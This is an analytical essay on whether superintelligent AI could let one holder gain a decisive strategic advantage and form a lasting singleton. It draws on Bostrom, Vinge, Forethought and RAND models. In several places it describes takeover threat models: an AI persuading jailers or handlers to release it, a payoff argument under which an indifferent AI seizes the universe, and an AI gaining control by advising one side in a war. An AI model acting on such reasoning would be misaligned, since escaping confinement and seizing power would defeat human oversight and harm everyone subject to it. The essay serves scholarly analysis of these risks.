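# Superintelligent AI, the concentration of power and control of the long-run future

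## The claim, its history and its premises

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but since the middle of the twentieth century mathematicians, and later philosophers, have asked what would happen if somebody did. Part of their answer is that a superintelligence, or whoever directs it, could gain an advantage that no rival could check, keep it for millions of years and so determine how civilisation develops, on Earth and perhaps well beyond it. The holder of this advantage might be the machine itself, a government, a company, or a few people who have altered their own minds. Critics dispute nearly every step of the argument, and some people who accept it do not object to the outcome it describes.

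### The basic terms

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined superintelligence partly by listing what does not count. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he excluded Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, because it was good at only one thing, and even there not vastly better than the best humans. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community. They can do things no single person could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and they do worse than an individual at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. This second exclusion matters for questions of power because people have long experience of restraining companies and states, but none of restraining a single mind that outdoes them all.

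There is less agreement on how much better than humans a system must be before it "greatly exceeds" them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished a mind like ours that merely runs faster, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that differs in kind. He doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to one human insight, and held that most speculation wrongly pictures only the faster human.

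Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar: AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expects the gap between the two to be short, and compares AI progress to a train that will probably pass through "Humanville Station" without stopping. Following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argues that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is probably smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence, so a machine that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might cross the rest of it quickly. This comparison is more an illustration than a measurement, since it assumes that one scale fits all these minds.

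Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Those goals don't have to be good, or shared by anyone else. In 2003, Bostrom described two ways a superintelligence could fail to benefit humanity: a well-meaning team could make a mistake in designing its goals, or its creators could successfully build it to serve only themselves. Progress on alignment reduces the danger of the first failure but does nothing to prevent the second. It may even help selfish creators, because a system that reliably does what they want is more useful to them than an erratic one.

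The last term is intelligence explosion: rapidly accelerating AI progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. Bostrom's 2014 book has a simple model of it, which the policy researcher Miles Brundage set out in a journal review. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance:

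dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is effort and R is recalcitrance. While humans supply the effort, O depends on budgets and staff. Beyond a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, and O rises as I rises. In the simplest case, where O is proportional to I, intelligence grows exponentially if R stays constant and faster than that if R falls. If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear, and if R rises more steeply still, progress slows down even though the system keeps getting more intelligent. So whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder.

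*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collects some early doubts about both halves of the fraction. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology, a proxy for effort, strongly affects how fast it advances. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thought AI research might hit a barrier of exponentially growing complexity, which would also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. (Bengio is now one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI, so his remark is better read as a possibility than as his current view.) A loose argument from economic history points the other way. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of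 that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom reports these figures but sensibly doesn't put much weight on them, since two past jumps are a weak basis for predicting a third.

### What "power" can mean

"Power" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. It can mean the ability to get results, such as curing a disease or winning a war. It can mean authority over people, who do as the holder tells them. It can also mean freedom from checks, when no court, electorate, rival or army can stop the holder. A brilliant laboratory has plenty of ability but almost no authority, while an elected president has authority over millions but faces checks every day.

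A superintelligence has ability by definition, but the argument that it would control the future needs much more, including freedom from checks. Bostrom moved from one to the other in a single passage, writing that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled", able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat any attempt to stop it. He suggested that it could develop weapons that would probably suffice to disarm a nuclear power safely, or, if its makers kept it on an isolated computer, persuade its handlers to let it out. Vinge had earlier made a similar point with a thought experiment in which you are locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely devise some "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. The thought experiment is persuasive up to a point, but it assumes that the jailers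 act on the advice and that the prisoner wants to leave. Ability leads to freedom from checks only through steps like these, and each of them could fail.

A superintelligent AI may hardly need authority over people to control their future. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Gorillas don't obey human governments, but people decide whether to clear or protect the forests where they live.

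### From Good to Bostrom

The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) places this remark at the start of a timeline of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, explained how machines could come to outstrip us. He sketched the argument in 1959 and gave it its famous form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last thing people ever had to invent, provided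 it was "docile enough to tell us" how to control it.

The whole problem of control sits in that proviso, and Good did not dwell on it. He was in fact in a hurry. The survival of humanity, according to the abstract of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. (He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a better guess than his dates turned out to be.)

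Vinge complained that Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity, a word that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others later made popular. He did not think governments could prevent it, because advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them in one place "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Vinge was mostly thinking of machines that surpass people, but he also raised the possibility that the people at the top would stay in charge and everyone else would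 lose. He passed on a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler about nanotechnology, that governments with such capable technology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) made this second possibility explicit. It defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently. One of its examples is a repressive world government formed by a small group that controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, so that the future reflects "only the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". This counts as existential even if nobody dies, because it is permanent. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but recoverable. His 2003 paper added that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take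 days rather than years, and a short note in 2005 gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

The 2014 book combined these pieces. In Brundage's account, it argues that a fast or moderately fast takeoff deserves serious attention, that one project might then get far enough ahead to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were, and that high intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. A critic could now reject one of these claims without rejecting the others. The book's main concern is a machine that escapes everyone's control. The argument about power is wider, because it applies equally if the machine does exactly what a few people want. Both Bostrom and Good also had reasons for building such a machine. In 2003 Bostrom still thought that the overall risk was lowest if superintelligence came "with great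 care, as soon as possible", since it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnological weapons.

### Why the whole future is at stake

Writers who speak of controlling "the future of the universe" mean the phrase almost literally. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, perhaps a billion, before the brightening Sun makes it too hot. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and a civilisation that could live around them might last as long. Written history covers about five thousand years, one two-hundred-thousandth of a billion. "The universe" here has to mean the part within reach, since Bostrom notes that the portion we could ever colonise appears to be finite even if the universe is infinite.

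The beginning of such a long period could shape the rest of it for at least two reasons. One is self-reproducing probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find on arrival. Bostrom lists them among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. A single launch could grow into a very large number of probes, all carrying the instructions of whoever sent the first. This assumes that the instructions survive repeated copying and that nobody with better technology overtakes the early fleet. The other reason is selection. In a race to colonise space, the winners would be the replicators that spend everything they have on making and sending out more replicators, and such a race could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun. Early choices could therefore determine what happens afterwards. The general term for this is lock-in, an event after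 which an important and previously uncertain feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. It gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology and other resources large enough to let the holder dominate the world.
3. The holder turns that advantage into a single highest authority, a singleton.
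4. That authority can last, for millions of years if it chooses to.
5. It can extend its control beyond Earth.
6. This would be bad, or wrong, or both.

Premises 4 and 5 are claims about what is feasible given physics, engineering and the nature of institutions, so a single well-described design would go a long way towards establishing them. Premises 1, 2 and 3 are claims about what is likely to happen, which no design can settle. A person may accept that one project could in principle outpace the rest of the world and still think it improbable. Hanson, for example, sees no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than everyone else. Premise 6 is a moral claim, and "bad" and "wrong" mean different things in it, because unchecked rule might give people pleasant lives and still wrong them.

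The full argument also requires all of its premises to be true. Suppose a reader treats the first five as predictions, changing "can" to "will" in premises 4 and 5, and gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then about 33 percent, or about 3 percent if each gets 50 percent. Bostrom argued that even a 1 percent chance of existential disaster would merit very serious attention, so a low probability is not enough to dismiss the argument. The argument can also keep some of its force if one premise is false. Without premise 5, one authority would still rule Earth, and without premise 3, several actors may hold power while a great many people have no say.

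Forecasts of when premise 1 might come true have a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and as of autumn 2026 about four years of that window remain. In 2014 Bostrom observed that the expected date for human-level machines had been receding by one year per year since the 1940s. He suggested that a prediction of two decades suits forecasters because it is near enough to attract attention and about as long as they have left in their careers. His own reading of expert opinion, which Brundage quotes, was that there was a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level AI by mid-century and some chance of it coming much earlier or much later. Developers and sceptics still disagree about how near superintelligence is.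 The failed forecasts are a reason to distrust any single date, but they are weak evidence that superintelligence is impossible. They mainly show that the problem was harder than the pioneers supposed, and how much harder is still an open question.

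## How a lead in AI could become decisive power

The argument's second premise is that a superintelligence would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. Many states and companies have led in an important technology, but none has gone on to rule the world, so defenders of the premise must explain why a lead in AI would be different. The answer depends mostly on how fast the leader keeps improving and how easily others can copy it.

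### What makes an advantage decisive

Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*, defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a holder that never uses the advantage still has it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. An entry titled *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, points out that a technology that would have let somebody dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler may also have to withstand every later attack.

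Several kinds of superiority fall short of a decisive advantage. The first project to build a superintelligence doesn't have one if a second project finishes a week later and can defend itself. The richest country can't give orders to a poor one that has nuclear missiles. A temporary monopoly helps only to the extent that its holder uses it before it ends. Even a strong military lead may not be enough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", a phrase that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* mentions alongside Bostrom's. A country could have that kind of superiority over each of its rivals and still find a war against them too damaging to be worth fighting.

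### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates it from the first American test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet one, on 29 August 1949. For those four years the United States had the most destructive weapon yet made and the world's largest economy, but it did not come to dominate the world or stop the Soviet Union from building the same weapon.

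The United States did try to keep its nuclear lead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, secretly controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and the shortage slowed the Soviet effort. But uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful once people looked for it, Soviet agents inside the American project passed on much of what they learned, and Stalin was willing to sacrifice the needs of an impoverished population to get a bomb. Groves knew more about the work than anybody, yet in November 1945 he told the Senate that a secret Soviet programme would probably take 15 to 20 years. As late as September 1948, the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. An AI developer that overestimates its lead as badly might make a bid for dominance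 with far less time than it thinks it has.

People who discuss the parallel disagree about what advantage the United States had. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the period as an opportunity to create a singleton, and reports that Americans seriously discussed building up their arsenal and using it as a threat. A participant in an online debate about *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also thought the country probably had a decisive advantage "but didn't push it", and asked to hear from someone who knew the history better.

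One member of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book took the opposite view (Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), pointing out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing capacity, in 1941 and 1942. Intercontinental missiles did not exist, so American bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. This seems the more realistic account of the military position, though it can't be tested.

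Sceptics conclude that a four-year monopoly on a revolutionary weapon was not enough for decisive power, even for the strongest economy on Earth. Those who believe AI could give a decisive advantage can answer that the Americans lacked the will to exploit their monopoly. Bostrom argued that human organisations may be too averse to risk to gamble on world domination. A member of Grace's group suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of global supremacy and destruction, while a machine without that aversion might accept it. A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argued more generally that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's values. A government that won't kill millions of people except in self-defence can't do everything its weapons make possible.

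Believers can also answer that Soviet scientists had to repeat only one feat, whereas the follower in an intelligence explosion would have to catch up with AI that kept improving at an accelerating rate. *Nuclear fallacy*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and claims that the winner's monopoly on AGI would last almost forever, which is far more than the nuclear case can support. Grace's comment on that case suggests a different reason for caution. The United States was already a large fraction of the world, and she thought that any small group inside it would have found domination hard.

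### From ability to power

An AI system's thinking gives it power only if it can be turned into control over people and things. Research is the most basic way to do this because it helps with all the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while cognitive labour from AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. Once AI's share of the effort rivals the human share, the total would surge, and the paper expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In its illustration, the years since 1925 pass ten times as fast, so the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At that speed, a one-year lead equals ten years of ordinary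 progress, roughly the difference between an air force of 1935 and one of 1945.

Better research could then produce better weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first state or company with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents cheaply. Its proponents expect swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and automated factories that mass-produce all of these. One proponent, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

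Cyber operations could help the leader disarm a rival as well as spy on it. A rival with nuclear weapons would be the hardest to disarm, because a handful of surviving missiles can deter an attacker that is superior in every other way. In a commentary, the legal research institute LawAI doubts that AGI would solve this problem. Nobody can directly hack a nuclear weapon that is not connected to a network, and physics limits how much information a sensor can recover from a submarine's engine noise after it has passed through churning seawater. An attacker might do better against the systems that transmit launch orders. But LawAI argues that governments would harden their arsenals if AGI looked likely to neutralise them. This argument is good if the threat develops over years, but weaker if it appears within months, because no navy can refit its submarines that fast.

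An AI system might persuade people who have the power it lacks to cooperate with it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that AI would do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some recent evidence casts doubt on this prediction, though it may not directly contradict it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than questionnaire answers, but donors may be happy to have given, and so may not have acted against their own interests. It is much harder to persuade an officer to disobey orders, or a guard to release a system he has been warned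 about, and other people are usually trying to talk him out of it.

A member of Grace's reading group suggested that a project could also eventually dominate the world economy without producing anything, if it could steal faster than the economy grows. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with robbing the world.

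### The arithmetic of a lead

Most of these routes work better the further ahead the leader is. Suppose that two projects follow the same path and that one is L months ahead of the other. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The same lead in months can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 4-month lead | 12-month lead |
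|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | about 400 | about 70 million |

The formula quickly produces absurd results such as the last figure, because a project that doubled every two weeks would run out of chips, electricity or ideas long before a year had passed.

The ratio between two AI projects' capabilities widens only while the leader is growing faster than the follower, as happens when growth accelerates and the leader reaches the faster phase first. The dominance doctrine makes the stronger claim that once AI systems do the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. But under steady exponential growth, the ratio stays the same. If both projects double every four months, a project that is twice as capable today will be twice as capable next year. Suppose instead that the leader starts four months ahead, which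 makes it twice as capable, and then begins to double every month. Over the next four months it grows sixteenfold while the follower only doubles, so it becomes 16 times as capable as the follower. Then the follower reaches the fast phase too, and the ratio stops rising. If the leader now runs into some limit, the follower catches up four months later.

So a lead of this kind may be temporary, and the leader has to use it before it ends. Bostrom thought that reaching strong superintelligence months ahead of others could give the leader enough time to deal with every potential rival. That can only be true if the leader can act in the physical world within those months.

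It is also unclear how large an advantage a factor of 16 would be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of computing power that would have produced the same improvement without better methods. It estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year, that better training algorithms add a factor of 3, and that improvements after training add roughly another 3. Together these multiply effective compute more than thirtyfold a year, so a four-month lead is worth a factor of about 3. But the paper also estimates that effective compute grew about ten-million-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released some four years apart. Counted in powers of ten, even a 400-fold lead is little more than a third of that growth. Such a lead could mean a large difference in ability, but no one can tell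 from the ratio alone whether the leader would win a war.

Rising budgets and human ingenuity account for much of these growth rates, so the rates don't show how much AI is speeding up its own development. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting for experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking and coding would at most double its output. A laboratory could therefore write much more code while making discoveries only modestly faster. A doubling time that shortens and stays short would be better evidence of such a speed-up.

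Eth and Davidson (2025) project such a change, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses their figures. They estimate that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and suggest that fully automated research could make this progress three to six times as fast. The doubling time would then be one or two months, and a four-month lead in software would be equivalent to having 4 to 16 times as much computing power, up from about 1.6 times today. The projection is for laboratories that no longer need human researchers, which nobody has yet observed.

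### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also reach a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) discusses whether one country could come to produce almost all of the world's output. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years. At that pace, a country four years ahead produces only about 10 percent more, and a country with eight times another's output keeps that ratio.

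AGI could change this by making labour something that an economy can manufacture. Output pays for more AI systems and robots, these produce more output, and growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The simplest model of this in the essay is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose that one country starts at 2 and another at 1, with k at 0.01 per year. The larger economy is twice the size of the smaller at first, three times after 25 years, six times after 40 and about fifty times after 49. In year 50 the formula makes it infinite, so the model can describe only the period before some resource runs short.

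The model assumes that countries don't trade, and trade changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the rest traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and would outgrow the United States. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers such a large starting share plausible. It suggests, by a loose analogy with Britain during the Industrial Revolution, that a lead in AI might raise the American share to about 70 percent, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

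But no country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and in the essay's illustration, a sudden end to trade might cut everybody's output to a third. Forethought replies that a leader whose economy doubles every year, or eventually every few weeks, would soon make up the loss. The leader might not even have to stop trading, since a credible threat to do so could win it terms that preserved its lead. An alliance that stopped trading with everyone else would also set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, and partners who foresee this may refuse to begin. But a single state can prevent its own regions from breaking away, and a shared ideology might hold an alliance together.

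The objection that worries Forethought most is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. It expects AI from American companies to end up directing workers in, say, German factories, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States and the companies would compete to sell to them. The new robots would then be in Germany, where engineers could take them apart and copy them. To prevent this, a government would have to ban many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It is unsure whether anyone would make that effort, but thinks a small group that had seized power might, as might a bloc of democracies that extended today's export controls on chips.

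It would be even harder for a single company to turn a lead in AI into decisive power. The world's productive physical capital is worth about 400 trillion dollars. Suppose that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires 1 trillion dollars' worth and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its factories and robots could copy themselves every month, it would end with 512 trillion dollars' worth. But the essay estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would have less than 2 trillion. According to a later note, a company that had already been through an intelligence explosion in software would have better prospects. Success would also require a government to let a private firm acquire most of the world's industry.

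Sytsma, at the American research organisation RAND, has built a more general model, which asks when an early lead closes by itself and when it compounds. The model follows the gaps between a leading and a following economy in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, in hardware and, in some versions, in other capital. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the heart of it is a pair of equations for the quality gap x and the use gap z:

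dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or, if negative, shrinks when left alone. At −0.14, for instance, the gap halves about every five years as the follower learns and copies. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how strongly better technology widens use. The gaps close if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ, meaning that copying outpaces the loop between use and improvement.

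Sytsma illustrates the two possibilities with invented numbers. In the first case, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the λs (0.0625) is larger than the product of β and ρ (0.005), so the lead fades. In the second case, both λs are −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of the λs (0.04) is now smaller than the product of β and ρ (0.81), so the lead compounds even though AI is not improving itself. An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive λₓ, which means that a larger gap in quality grows faster.

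Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. That share rose from 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the hundredfold cases, and the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop.

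These shares depend on Sytsma's choice of inputs and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start. β and ρ were each drawn from 0 to 1, with no historical data behind them. The model also leaves out alliances and loss of control over the AI, and Sytsma says that economic dominance on this scale would not necessarily let the leader coerce anyone. Sytsma also tested whether the follower could fight back by restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest version of these measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 percent of cases with one. Much of the dispute about decisive advantage therefore depends on whether AI progress is self-reinforcing.

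### What could hold a leader back

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence alone gives a system power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have vastly more of this power than people of ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they have accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions. They argue that a very clever system without these things would be weak, and that people can decide how much access to them it gets. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly.

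One answer to this is the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which came up in Grace's reading group. Twice, a few hundred men brought down an empire of millions. Other members objected that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, fought alongside large numbers of local rebels, and owed much of their success to diseases to which they were immune. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI progress, replied that an AI would have help from rebels too. It could advise one side in a human war and end up in charge. His reply shows that a newcomer can use the power of its allies. But Cortés could not have planned the epidemics, so the case is poor evidence that superior intelligence wins by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also has less force when humans control the superintelligence. A government with a superintelligence already has an army and a treasury, and doesn't need to persuade anyone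 to release it from confinement.

Physical limits apply to any leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress would be uneven. It would be fast in mathematics, computer science and other fields where thought and simulation are enough, and slower in fields such as particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Institutions also cause delays. During the Covid pandemic, a key American meeting about authorising the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A leader might skip such procedures, but it would still need time to build factories. Bottlenecks don't always help the follower, though. In Sytsma's model, scarce hardware can protect the leader, whose higher income lets it buy more chips than the follower can afford.

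That leaves copying, which has ended commanding technological leads before. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that accompanies Sytsma's study of the same name, cites Britain's early monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American controls on chip exports. Forethought attributes R1's success partly to techniques copied from American companies, and adds that even OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model, o1, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. Each open release like this limits how far ahead of everyone else the leader can be. In August 2026 a report from the Center for a New American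 Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States prepare to copy AGI technology, by reverse engineering or theft, if China gets it first.

Rivals might find it harder to copy the leader when copying matters most. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would drop sharply once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The leader could also keep its strongest models to itself. Such secrecy is plausible for software, but Forethought thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting a single chip or robot to take apart. According to the essay accompanying Sytsma's study, a follower with equally good models may still fall behind economically if it cannot use them as widely.

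Grace argued that until a system does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project approaching that threshold can therefore expect to have close competitors. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid change could still produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most people. A firm with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if everyone suddenly realised that AI research was worth more than anything else. He thought this was unlikely and that clearer communication could make it even less so. If the change were slow, he saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional.

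States may act on the expectation of a decisive advantage whether or not it is correct. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that belief in an overwhelming and lasting reward for coming first drives an all-out race, and that such a race is itself dangerous. They recommend that the United States put less effort into winning it and more into making its AI industry resilient and countering its rivals' military uses of AI. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to rush or to attack whoever is ahead.

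## The idea of a single highest world authority

The argument's third premise is that the holder of a decisive advantage would use it to establish a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he wrote that this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

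Whether the holder of an advantage would go this far depends on what it wants. In a 2008 online debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to leave one party with the option of becoming a singleton, and stressed that this implies nothing about how the party will use the option. But he thought the choice was obvious for an AI indifferent to people. If sharing its technology and trading is worth 10 units to the AI and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, it takes over. Yudkowsky made these figures up, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. With these figures, an AI that risked only the 10 units should try even with a 2 percent chance of success. Human holders are harder to predict. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that the first project to build AGI might give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that the decision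 would be up to the project.

### What counts as a singleton

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. The term describes where final authority lies, not how many people share it or how well they rule. A loose federation whose members could leave at will would not qualify, because it could not prevent a member from leaving, arming itself and becoming a threat. The United Nations falls well short because it can't tax anyone or overrule its strongest members.

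Bostrom made the concept wider than world government to include arrangements that don't look like governments. One of his examples is a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Such a machine would presumably have control over taxation even if it never collected a tax, because control is an ability. A machine that could only block one kind of weapon would be a doubtful case. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton must resemble a large, rigid, meddling bureaucracy. A singleton might contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing different ends, as a liberal state does. It might also contain nobody, since, as LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry on a discussion site, points out, a singleton could wipe out civilisation on coming to power and still be one.

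Bostrom's strangest example is a moral code that tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, Bostrom counts the code and its followers as a single agency. He says the same of a world in which all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values. An entry on the EA Forum tests for whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Counting these cases stretches the term "decision-making agency", since people who share a goal can still fight over how to reach it. The moral code also has to survive a large group abandoning it at once, so its followers would need to be able to detect and defeat such a group, which looks much more like ordinary government.

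A government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. It could therefore stop being a singleton without losing any control over Earth, because a colony on Mars had become able to defend itself. To remain one, it would have to control who leaves and what they take with them. Two nuclear superpowers that together dominated everyone else would not be a singleton either, because neither could remove the threat from the other. They would have to merge their decisions in a way that neither could undo. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

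According to Bostrom, all these cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each has a reason to act alone. Because the concept also covers federations, moral codes and unobtrusive machines, a high probability that some singleton will form is a poor guide to the probability of a dictator. Only a singleton with a definite holder would give one party the control of the future that the argument about superintelligence describes.

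Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to prevent "any" threat to itself, which may be impossible. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) defines an inevitable threat as one that will eliminate an agency whatever it does, even if the agency can delay it. A universal inevitable threat would do this to every possible agency. The most likely candidate is the heat death of the universe, a state of maximum disorder in which nothing can process information or make decisions. The universe might instead tear itself apart or collapse, or some essential resource might run out. In vacuum decay, a bubble of altered physics would spread at the speed of light and might destroy everything it reached. If even one universal inevitable threat is real, nothing could meet Bostrom's definition as he wrote it.

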